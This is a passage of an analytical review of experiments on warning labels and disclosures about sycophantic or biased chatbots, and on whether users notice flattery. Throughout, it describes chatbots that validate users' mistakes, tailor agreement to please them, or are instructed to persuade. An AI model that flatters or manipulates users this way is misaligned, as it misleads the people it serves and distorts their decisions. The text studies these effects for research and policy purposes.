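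| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The identity label had no detectable effect, as in the British persuasion experiment. Both sycophancy labels made people think slightly worse of the chatbot, but neither reliably changed how they saw their own conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what people think of an AI and how much it influences them, and that warnings may therefore give a false sense of protection.

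### How much the null result rules out

As in the British experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues decided before collecting data how small an effect had to be to count as negligible. They set the limit at 0.15 standard deviations and would rule out a benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below it.

By this rule, the experiment rules out a worthwhile benefit in only two of the six comparisons. Both concern willingness to make amends, where the benefit could be at most 0.14 for the identity label and 0.09 for the label that mentioned harms. For the plain sycophancy label, it could be as large as 0.17. On feeling in the right, the benefit could be as large as 0.19 for the plain sycophancy label and 0.20 for the label that mentioned harms. The identity label's interval ends at 0.15, which is at the limit.

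The abstract is therefore accurate in saying that the labels did not reliably reduce the chatbot's influence. The paper's later statement that warning labels "do not reduce users' susceptibility" is stronger than its own rule allows. If the plain label really lowered people's sense of being right by 0.08 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about 30% of the time.

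The contrast between perception and influence is also less sharp than it seems. The label that mentioned harms lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and people's sense of being right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two differ by about 0.02, much less than the second's margin of error of about ±0.11. The evidence for a contrast is stronger for willingness to make amends, where the label's estimated effect was almost exactly zero.

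Even the changes in trust were small. The largest difference in the table was 0.18 standard deviations, which means that a randomly chosen person who saw the label would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen person who saw no banner about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label did nothing. A change that small might not affect behaviour much even if trust drives behaviour. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbots, found a correlation of 0.22 between people's trust in AI and their compliance with the chatbot. If that correlation came entirely from the effect of trust on compliance, lowering trust by 0.18 standard deviations would lower compliance by about 0.04 standard deviations (0.22 × 0.18). Ibrahim and colleagues had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

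Their result has at least two explanations. One is that people recognised the chatbot's bias and it swayed them anyway, as the second view holds. The other is that the banner barely changed how most people saw the chatbot, and so did little to help them recognise its bias. Testing a much blunter warning would help show which explanation is right. The chatbot had instructions to take the user's side, but the banner said only that it "may" agree.

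The experiment also cannot show what share of the chatbot's influence the labels removed, because every participant talked to the flattering version. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task but gave some participants a chatbot that did not flatter them, and found that the flattering one made people less willing to repair a conflict. Without such a comparison group, a benefit of 0.08 standard deviations is hard to judge. If flattery raised people's sense of being right by 0.2 standard deviations, the label removed 40% of the effect, but if flattery raised it by 0.8, the label removed 10%.

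How much a model's bias sways people probably varies with the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no significant difference between objective and sycophantic chatbots in how often people changed their opinions in policy discussions.

### Training people to work around sycophancy

A user can try to give a sycophantic model less to agree with, instead of discounting its answer. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, tried to teach this to 60 people with little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by how useful they would be in an imagined survival situation, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it.

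All participants watched a video that explained sycophancy, so the experiment tests what further training adds, not the effect of the explanation itself. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other learned to watch for agreement and counter it with five techniques, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

In these conversations, the assistant could repeat a user's mistakes in its advice to her. On average, participants' first rankings put about two items in the top six that experts did not. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.25 more wrong items in the assistant's recommendations. When the assistant repeated more of a participant's errors, the participant's final ranking was also less accurate. Koyuturk and colleagues point out that this repetition need not be an attempt to please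 the user, because language models tend to reuse whatever is already prominent in the conversation.

After the sycophancy training, the odds that the assistant would put a participant's wrong items in exactly the same positions were about a quarter of what they would have been with the general tips. But moving a useless item from second place to third helps the user very little. The training did not detectably reduce how many of the errors the assistant repeated, and it did not make the final rankings more accurate.

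With only 60 people, the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit. The estimate for repeated errors is consistent with the training cutting the odds by nearly half or more than doubling them. The improvement in the order of the wrong items is also less certain than it looks, because the group that received the sycophancy training started with higher agreement on that order, so its agreement could have fallen further by chance. At most, the study suggests that an awareness video and a list of techniques do not reliably produce better decisions.

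### What two states have proposed

Ibrahim and colleagues connect their work to two state measures on companion chatbots, which are designed for social and emotional conversation. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default repeat this notice and suggest a break at least every three hours. New York's Senate Bill S9051, from the 2025–2026 session, aims to stop AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

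California's notice tells users that a companion is an AI, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect this to reduce flattery's influence. The notice could still serve other purposes, such as preventing a child from believing that the companion is a person. Most participants in the label experiment were between 25 and 44, so its results may not apply to the minors both measures are meant to protect. New York's approach restricts what the product may do, so it does not depend on users correcting for bias.

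### Why warnings seem to work against persuasion but not flattery

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that an intent disclosure halved a chatbot's political influence, and Orchinik and Rand reported nearly the same reduction from a general warning. The sycophancy label looks like a failure by comparison, partly because of how the researchers expressed their results.

| | Intent disclosure (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | General warning (Orchinik and Rand) | Sycophancy label (Ibrahim and colleagues) |
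|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned | This chatbot has orders to change your opinion | Language models can be set up to persuade and may be selective | This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong |
| When they learned it | Before the chat | Before the chat | During the chat |
| Which way the model pushed | Towards a campaign's policy | Usually against the user's opinion | Towards the user's own side |
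| What the researchers measured | Attitude before and after | Attitude before and after | Sense of being right, after only |
| Reduction in influence (standard deviations) | 0.25 | roughly 0.08 | 0.08 |

The figure for the general warning is a rough conversion. In the British experiment, 6.8 points was 0.25 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was about 27 points. If attitudes varied about as much in the American studies, their pooled reduction of 2.1 points is about 0.08 standard deviations, the same as the estimate for the plain sycophancy label.

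One of these effects counts as a success and the other as a null result partly because Orchinik and Rand could measure theirs more precisely. They had more participants, and they measured attitudes before and after the conversation, which removes much of the variation between individuals. They could also express the reduction as a share of the movement in the control group, while Ibrahim and colleagues had no comparable figure to divide by.

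This probably does not explain the whole difference. The intent disclosure had an effect of 0.25, larger than 0.20, the largest effect within the intervals for either sycophancy label. The comparison is only approximate because the outcomes were different.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not seem personally relevant, but general wording is unlikely to be the main problem. People often accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them, which psychologists call the third-person effect. A man who reads that a chatbot may agree with him when he is wrong can believe it and still think he was right this time. But the general political warning did not mention the user's own conversation either, and it worked about as well as the version that named the direction of persuasion.

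The subject must also have mattered to participants, since they were discussing a real conflict in their own lives. In older forewarning experiments, warnings worked best on topics people cared about, but those people were preparing to defend their own opinions. When a chatbot takes users' side, caring about the dispute may make them more willing to accept its support.

This points to the motive to resist, which fits the evidence better than the other explanations. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic policy with ChatGPT after stating a view of it that most economists reject. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. These participants were harder to persuade than people who saw no such warning, and they pushed back more during the conversation, as people in the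 British experiment did.

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that a sycophantic model produces in political discussions. If warnings worked because the subject was politics, they should have worked there as well. Whether the model opposes the user or agrees with her seems to matter more.

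Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no significant sign that the intent disclosure provoked less arguing back among people who already supported the policy. This complicates the explanation, because those people should have argued back less if resistance served only to defend their own opinions. People may therefore dislike being manipulated even when they agree with the manipulator. A label disclosing that a company had trained its chatbot to flatter users so that they would keep coming back might provoke some of the same resistance, because it would reveal a purpose, whereas the sycophancy labels described only a tendency.

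Flattery may also work through feelings that a warning does not change. The sycophancy labels left people feeling just as understood, validated and cared for as before, as this explanation predicts, but the experiment did not test whether those feelings caused people to think they were in the right. Emotion alone does not seem to make a warning useless. Orchinik and Rand's first study included a chatbot that used emotional appeals, and they found no significant variation in the warning's effect across their studies and topics. However, a listener can still reject an emotional argument for new housing, whereas feeling understood involves no claim to reject.

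Timing might matter as well. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that warnings may have to appear alongside the biased suggestions, and *AI Watchdog* gives this some support. In that study, a just-in-time warning reduced compliance with a chatbot's manipulative tactics, although people flagged no more of the tactics and reported no greater awareness of them. Influence can evidently fall without a measurable change in what people say they noticed, which is the reverse of the pattern Ibrahim and colleagues report. Their banner was visible throughout the conversation, so a warning probably has to do more than stay on the screen. It may need to appear when the model does something the user should question.

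Even if a label persuades people to ignore flattery, it doesn't give them the frank advice they missed. Suppose a man rates himself 5 out of 7 for being in the right after an argument with his sister. A flattering chatbot raises this to 5.5, while a frank one would have described her side of the argument and lowered it to 4. If a label persuades him to ignore the flattering chatbot completely, he goes back to 5, still a point higher than if he had received frank advice, because the label doesn't describe his sister's side. A voter who ignores a campaign's chatbot, by contrast, removes all of its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing the model itself so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it validates anyone, which could supply the information a label leaves out.

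## The view that disclosure can leave users worse off

Suppose the woman with the two debts learns that her chatbot flatters people, and stops trusting it. A month later she asks it when a tax bill is due. It gives the correct date, but she no longer believes what it says about money, so she ignores the answer, pays late and is fined. The warning was true, but she applied it to a question about a tax deadline, which has little to do with a tendency to flatter.

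People who hold this view worry that news of one flaw will lead users to reject what the model gets right. They also worry that whoever discloses a bias may then feel free to increase it. For example, a lender that has told customers its chatbot favours the lender's own loans may make the chatbot push those loans harder, since the customers have been warned. Establishing this view requires showing that disclosure leaves people with worse decisions or beliefs than they would otherwise have had, not just that it lowers their trust.

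### When the flaw is in the confidence scores

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examines a flaw that affects an AI's stated confidence but not its answers. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. After each guess, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was a script that answered 70% of the photographs correctly in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Each person practised on ten photographs, filled in a questionnaire and then judged 30 more.

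Without help, only 26% of people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one identified the problem. Most of the rest thought the scores were about right.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added help during the practice round. People read beforehand whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the correct answer after each photograph and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. This time 74% identified the overconfidence and 76% the underconfidence.

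| | Overconfident AI: no help → help | Underconfident AI: no help → help | Well-calibrated AI: no help → help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's predictions (rating) | 5.22 → 4.42 | 4.99 → 4.42 | 5.17 → 5.01 |
| Advice adopted | 70% → 46% | 40% → 45% | 57% → 59% |
| Misuse rate (following wrong advice) | 41% → 32% | 30% → 32% | 28% → 29% |
| Disuse rate (not using right advice) | 73% → 80% | 83% → 80% | 73% → 73% |
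| Gain in accuracy over people's first answers (points) | 7.2 → 8.0 | 6.5 → 7.0 | 11.9 → 12.5 |

When the AI was overconfident, the help made people less likely to follow its wrong advice. It also made them trust the AI's predictions less, though these were as accurate as before, and they used its right answers less.

The disuse rates look very high because they appear to be shares of all the photographs on which the AI was right, including those where the person had already given the same answer. If so, people with the overconfident AI switched to a correct answer on about 5.6 of the 30 photographs without help and 4.1 with it. Their net gains were 2.2 photographs without help and 2.4 with it, so they must have abandoned a correct answer about 3.5 times and 1.7 times, respectively. With help, each person therefore abandoned nearly two fewer correct answers but also made about one and a half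 fewer corrections, which is roughly what would happen if people became more cautious about switching in general.

The underconfident AI gives better evidence that learning about one flaw lowers people's trust in an AI more generally. People who learned that the AI was right more often than it claimed should have followed it more. Instead, they trusted its predictions less than people who had received no help did, and adopted its advice about as often. The feedback alone doesn't explain this, because people with the well-calibrated AI also received feedback and their trust did not fall significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge computers by social rules, and so see overconfidence as arrogance and underconfidence as a lack of skill.

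Still, disclosure did not measurably reduce users' accuracy in these experiments. For the overconfident AI, the 0.8-point improvement is compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.4 points to a gain of about 4.0, and a gain of 4.0 would have closed most of the gap with the well-calibrated AI. The comparison is also weaker than a randomised one because Li and colleagues assigned people at random within each experiment but ran the experiments separately. The results support the claim that disclosure can fail to help, and they show how it might do harm, but they don't show that it made people's decisions worse.

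The disclosure was fairly simple to use. A person with the overconfident AI could have subtracted ten points from each of its confidence scores and switched to its answer only when the result was higher than her confidence in her own. If she was 70% sure of Chicago and the AI gave New York a score of 85%, she would correct the score to 75% and switch. If the AI gave New York 75%, she would correct that to 65% and keep her answer. With the underconfident AI, she would have added ten points instead.

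But the notice did not tell the user to subtract ten points. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. A user who applied that gap would have corrected the AI's average confidence from 80% to 60%, below the 65% accuracy that people managed unaided, and would have had good reason to ignore the AI. She could have found the right correction by comparing the AI's accuracy in practice with its average score, but few people would think to do so. Subtracting ten also helps only if the AI tended to give its right answers higher scores. Li and colleagues did not guarantee this, because they fixed only the average score and let individual scores vary by up to 15 points either way.

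### Warning people about a truthful chatbot

People can learn how far off a model's confidence scores are when it labels photographs, because each photograph has a correct label. Political bias is harder to measure and easier to allege. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports the ChatGPT experiment on economic policy mentioned earlier, in which people were harder to persuade after reading that the model leaned towards the opposing party. That result looks less like a success for disclosure given what the chatbot was arguing for.

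Participants held economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the consensus view among academic economists over three rounds, using persuasive arguments and a persuasive tone but never fabricating evidence. Agreement with the misconception, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after a warning that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party, and by 0.86 after a stronger version that added political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, head of the company that makes ChatGPT.

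The stronger warning therefore cut persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). It also reduced full reversals, in which people dropped the misconception or chose the opposing statement, from 34.4% to 22.1%. If the economists are right, the warning led about 12 in every 100 people to keep a false belief they would otherwise have given up.

The warning gave the direction of the bias, so people could have applied it selectively. For example, if a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left and it then argues against rent control, she has reason to take the argument more seriously because it goes against the supposed bias. Yet when DiGiuseppe and Robison took account of whether a misconception fitted the person's party, they found that the warnings still reduced persuasion. People seem to have discounted the source as a whole. They still engaged with it, though,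 writing more after the stronger warning, and a comparison of the transcripts showed little sign that they had become more dismissive.

The distrust also extended beyond the conversation. People who saw the stronger warning were less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions (by 0.20 standard deviations) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less in general (by 0.10). For someone who holds a mistaken belief, reluctance to hear it challenged could do more harm in the long run than one unpersuasive chat.

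The experiment is seriously limited as evidence about honest disclosure, though, because Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats read that the same model leaned right. DiGiuseppe and Robison used real facts about Altman, but told participants afterwards that research on the direction of such biases was inconclusive. So they tested the effect of an accusation of bias, and an accurate account of a measured lean might have a different effect. Some resistance to the chatbot was also reasonable, since it had been instructed to persuade and the warning didn't mention this.

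Another group read a warning that didn't specify a direction, and their agreement with the misconception ended up only 0.03 points higher than that of people who saw no warning. The margin of error is consistent with a cut in persuasion of up to about 17%, well short of 28%. By contrast, Orchinik and Rand tested a general warning that cut belief change by a quarter to a half.

The wording probably explains much of the difference, though nobody has tested both warnings in one experiment. Orchinik and Rand alerted people to possible manipulation, whereas the warning without a direction was partly reassurance. It described diverse training data, a design meant to give balanced responses and companies working to reduce bias, then advised people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". Nothing in it suggested that anyone wanted to change the reader's mind.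 The two results may also be closer than the percentages imply, because Orchinik and Rand's effect, measured in standard deviations, is small enough to fall within the other study's margin of error.

### Telling people to be sceptical

A company could ask users to be careful without naming a specific flaw in its model. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such an instruction in four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants classified either abstract shapes as one of two types or pictures as real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right about 90% of the time at the start and at the end, but in between its accuracy fell in steps to 45%.

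Everyone learned that the AI was good at the task and could make errors. One group, the sceptical group, was also advised to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. Peters and Scharlau used the change in d′ to measure how much the AI's advice improved people's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. The improvement was 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, a difference too small to mean much. Correct advice helped the sceptical group less, by 0.13, and wrong advice hurt the two groups about equally.

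This pattern fits the third view, but the difference is small. The sceptical group accepted 85.1% of the right advice and the other group 85.9%, and one of the four experiments pointed towards a benefit from scepticism. Peters and Scharlau compare their instruction to chatbot disclaimers, which they doubt do much to change how people use the answers. They also cite a study by Bo and colleagues (2024) in which a disclaimer reduced overreliance, but that disclaimer stayed on screen, whereas Peters and Scharlau gave their instruction only at the start.

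### When the adviser changes the advice

In all these experiments, the AI gave the same advice whether or not people had been warned about it. Human advisers, however, can change their advice in response to a disclosure, and Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that they may give worse advice as a result. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, which has the same title and covers the same experiment.

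The 147 participants, all students, each acted as an adviser or an estimator. Estimators saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more the closer they came to its value. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. In one of the three groups, advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimate was too high, and in one of those a bold line under the suggestion disclosed this.

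| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's answer | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
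| Adviser's earnings per jar | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest raised their suggestions by $4.00. Estimators allowed for the conflict, but their answers moved only about $2.50 further from the suggestions than without disclosure, too little to offset the extra exaggeration. The estimators made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has had fair warning. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports support for both from later studies. People judged biased advice less unethical when a disclosure came first. Many advisers who changed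 their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, although a smaller group held back for fear that obvious exaggeration would backfire.

The coin-jar results are less clear-cut than the conclusion. The difference in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). People also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice could accidentally bring them closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average answer was within two cents of the true average, and the larger errors came from individual answers that were far too high or far too low.

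*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) describes a second experiment, which addressed some of these problems by using the sale prices of real houses in Pittsburgh and pairing each estimator with one adviser for four rounds. Cain reports that advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average when they did not disclose it and $255,394 when they did, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Loewenstein and colleagues report that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

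The findings about advisers have replicated better than the findings about estimators. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Sunita Sah in 2019, as successful. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made estimators less accurate or led them to discount advice more, although estimators did earn less with disclosure when her data were combined with the original study's. In other experiments, Sah found that advisers in some settings gave less biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

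### A company that writes its own model's disclosure

A company that publishes a notice about its own model resembles the advisers, because it controls both the advice and the warning. Suppose the lender's chatbot overstates the savings from a consolidation loan by $200, and a new notice leads customers to subtract $100 from whatever it claims. If the lender then changes the instructions so that the chatbot overstates the savings by $400, customers who still subtract $100 will overestimate the savings by $300 and be worse off than before the notice. This could also happen without a decision by the lender. If it trains the chatbot to increase sales, and the notice makes customers harder to convince, training could favour more exaggerated claims.

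The persuasion experiments with AI could not have detected this. The chatbot that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used could not adapt to the disclosure, so the halving they found applies to cases where the operator does not change the chatbot in response.

Moral licensing would have to affect the company's staff. Engineers who know that users see a bias warning under the chat window might feel less pressure to remove the bias, and managers might find it easier to postpone the work. This is plausible, but none of these experiments studied a company, where many people share the decision and a bad one can lead to a lawsuit or critical news coverage.

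Disclosure can also change the behavior of whoever has to make it. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure rules have worked in areas such as health and safety, the benefit has tended to come more from changes by the companies that disclose than from changes by the people who read the notice. A company that had to publish its model's measured rate of sycophancy every quarter would have a reason to reduce it. A notice that the model "may reflect bias" gives the company much less reason to act, because it stays true however large the bias is.

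Companies that choose their own disclosure wording will probably choose vague boilerplate. Cain describes a test of such boilerplate with 112 students, who first saw a suggested answer 50% too high or too low and then estimated quantities such as the population of the United States. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who "may have been trying to get you to answer one way or another", while others read which way that person wanted to push them. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and none of the disclosures made a significant difference. Even precise wording may therefore not help, at least with numbers that people can barely estimate unaided.

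Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *The Burden of Disclosure* reports six experiments with human advisers in which disclosure could make people trust advice less and still feel more pressure to follow it. In one, an adviser stood to win a prize if the other person picked the worse of two gambles. Loewenstein and colleagues put compliance with that bad advice at 52% without disclosure and 81% with it. People did not want to seem unhelpful or imply that the adviser was corrupt, and they complied less when they could choose in private or when the disclosure came secretly from an outside source. This finding probably matters less for chatbots, because few users would worry about insulting a lender's chatbot, though someone attached to a companion chatbot might.

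### More specific warnings and more practice

Much of this evidence concerns poor warnings, so it does not show that a good one would do harm. The notice about overconfidence illustrated the wrong gap, the political warning gave the two parties opposite messages, and the instruction to be sceptical did not indicate which images the AI would get wrong. A better notice for the city photographs would state that the AI is right 70% of the time, that its scores run ten points too high, and that users should subtract ten. Li and colleagues recommend teaching people the difference between an AI's confidence and its accuracy, so that distrust of one does not lead to distrust of the other.

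Ten practice photographs were also too few for people to learn much from experience. An AI that is right 80% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of getting seven or fewer out of ten right, so users who see seven correct answers can't tell whether a stated 80% is accurate. More practice might help. Loewenstein and colleagues cite work suggesting that many rounds of feedback can teach people how to respond to a disclosed conflict of interest, but they doubt that real life often offers such feedback. A chatbot company could provide it in a short tutorial, using questions with known answers.

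Comparing a model's answer with another source may also help, though this is demanding. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people given one piece of biased advice barely discounted it, whether or not the adviser had disclosed their interests. People gave the biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time, both advisers had disclosed their interests, and the biased advice was clearly slanted. A chatbot user could ask a second model the same question, but she would need to know that it did not share the first model's bias.

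Some of the lost trust is justified. An AI that misjudges its own accuracy gives people less useful information than one that doesn't, and a user who learns of one fault may reasonably suspect others until she has evidence about them. The case for harm is strongest when people already have that evidence and still discount the answers, as in the second city-photograph experiment. Even there, a specific correction was possible because the flaw could be quantified. No one can give a voter a similar numerical correction for an argument about rent control. The most useful warning for her may be one that names what the model tends to leave out, though she would still have to look for it elsewhere.

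## Do people notice agreement-seeking when nobody tells them?

A disclosure adds little if people already know what is in it, as with the label in the British experiment that told people they were talking to an AI. A notice about sycophancy would be just as redundant if users could usually tell when a chatbot was agreeing with them to please them. If they can't, the notice can add more, but they may also find it harder to believe because nothing in their own conversations will seem to confirm it.

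### Open and hidden agreement

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviour they covered along two dimensions. Sycophancy can be directed at a user's position, meaning her claims and opinions, or at the user as a person. It can also be explicit, through open agreement or praise, or implicit, through framing, omission or tone. The table illustrates each kind with the woman with two debts and gives the number of papers that covered it. Some papers covered several kinds.

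| Directed at | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | Agrees that paying off the larger debt first saves more interest (44 papers) | Explains how to make extra loan payments and never mentions the card's 22% rate (11 papers) |
| Opinions and preferences | Agrees that clearing debt matters more than a holiday (30) | Lists only the reasons that favour her priorities (16) |
| Traits | Calls her gifted with money (12) | Judges her budget by a lower standard (1) |
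| Emotions | Says she is right to be furious with her bank (11) | Leaves out bad news because she sounds stressed (5) |

About three-quarters of these entries are in the explicit column, so researchers know least about the forms that users are presumably least likely to spot. A model that shows one form also doesn't reliably show the others. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark that tests whether models give in when a user disputes a fact, but as the least sycophantic on one that examines validation and framing in personal advice.

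Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 specialists, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem. The specialists broadly agreed that slanted framing of a user's opinions is sycophantic, but disagreed about whether softened feedback or avoided criticism is. Their disagreement is partly about what the word means, but it matters when writing a notice, because readers told that a chatbot "may be sycophantic" will probably watch for compliments and overlook omissions.

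People can recognise sycophancy when someone asks them about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than mildly sycophantic ones by 2.32 standard deviations, a gap large enough that a random rating from the high group would exceed one from the mild group about 95% of the time. But the participants were answering a questionnaire about sycophancy, which prompted them to look for it, and people get no such prompt in an ordinary conversation.

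### Quiet agreement and obvious flattery

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, gave people no such hint. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for an average of about six minutes. Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and asked for the person's opinion. Adaptive chatbots then took the person's side, stressing the benefits to supporters and the risks to sceptics, while consistent chatbots kept presenting both. Half of each kind gave compliments such as "That's an excellent point!", and half kept a neutral, professional tone.

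Participants then rated how much they agreed that the chatbot felt artificial, seemed insincere or was pretending something to please its users. Less agreement meant a higher authenticity score. The scale comes close to measuring whether people noticed sycophancy.

| Authenticity (1 to 7) | Adaptive | Consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Taking the user's side lowered authenticity scores by 0.48 points when the chatbot was complimentary and raised them by 0.38 when the chatbot was neutral. This interaction between stance and tone was statistically significant (p = .033).

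Authenticity was in turn linked to trust. Sun and Wang fitted a model in which the chatbot's stance affects how authentic it seems, authenticity affects trust, and the chatbot's tone changes the first of these effects. A complimentary tone lowered adaptation's effect through authenticity by an estimated 0.16 points for trust in the chatbot's competence, 0.14 for emotional trust and 0.12 for the intention to use it again. But people rated authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so the results don't establish that one caused the other.

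These results suggest that quiet agreement earns more trust than obvious flattery. Sun and Wang propose that people take a single friendly signal at face value but begin to suspect a tactic when praise and agreement arrive together. Of the roughly 56 people who talked to the complimentary, adaptive chatbot, 26 made sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". A man who used the neutral, adaptive version also noticed that it agreed with him, but he wrongly assumed this was because he was making good points.

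Adaptation also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws in what the chatbot told them. This fits the earlier suggestion that users find little to resist in an agreeable chatbot.

The evidence for this is weak, though. The interaction accounts for only about 2% of the variation in authenticity that the other factors leave unexplained (partial eta squared = .02). In the most important comparison, between the two adaptive chatbots, the neutral one scored 0.54 points higher. Judging from the published standard errors, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.56 points, so the difference just misses statistical significance.

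It is also unclear whether participants noticed the difference in tone. They rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 for warmth and friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but it would not be with their standard errors of 0.11, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The gap was 0.70 in a pilot study. If people could barely tell the tones apart, it is hard to believe that tone reversed the effect of agreement.

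Opinions about driverless cars also can't be marked right or wrong, so the experiment cannot show that anyone's trust was misplaced. It does give some reason to doubt that people can sense tailoring. Averaged over the two tones, the adaptive chatbots scored 3.82 for authenticity and the consistent ones 3.87. The sample was small enough that it could have missed a true difference of nearly half a point, but the difference should have been larger than that if people reliably noticed the tailoring.

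### Wrong dates and real quarrels

When a chatbot's answers are plainly right or wrong, sycophancy can lead people to stop using it. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. People gave an answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question, but it was optional for the other two. On all three questions, 47 of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT used it and followed its answer, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

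Carro also showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people with the sycophantic chatbot, reported trust fell significantly in the half who saw the answers (p = .0016) but not in the half who didn't (p = .26). This suggests people lost trust because they saw the chatbot's mistakes. But each half had only about 25 people, and Carro did not test whether trust fell more in one half than in the other.

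Some people became suspicious without seeing the correct answers. Of the 16 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, 15 said its answers were unreliable, and 12 said this was because it agreed with them. Following it meant keeping their own answers, because it endorsed whatever they had guessed, and they had nothing better to switch to.

In March 2026, *Science* published a version of Cheng and colleagues' study that found the opposite effect on trust. It covers three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned their behaviour. Those with the endorsing chatbot felt 1.03 points more in the right on a seven-point scale and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot 8 to 9% more, depending on the kind of trust, and were 13% more willing to use it again.

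The effect on people's sense of being in the right is roughly 0.6 standard deviations. By comparison, Ibrahim and colleagues' plain warning label lowered that sense by an estimated 0.08, if at all.

Many people in these experiments seem to have taken the flattery for a fair assessment. They often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Such remarks were about as common among users of the condemning chatbot, according to an earlier version of the paper by Cheng and colleagues. In another of the experiments, people who thought the adviser was more objective were more affected by its flattery. This is a correlation, but it is what we would expect if failing to notice sycophancy makes people more vulnerable to it.

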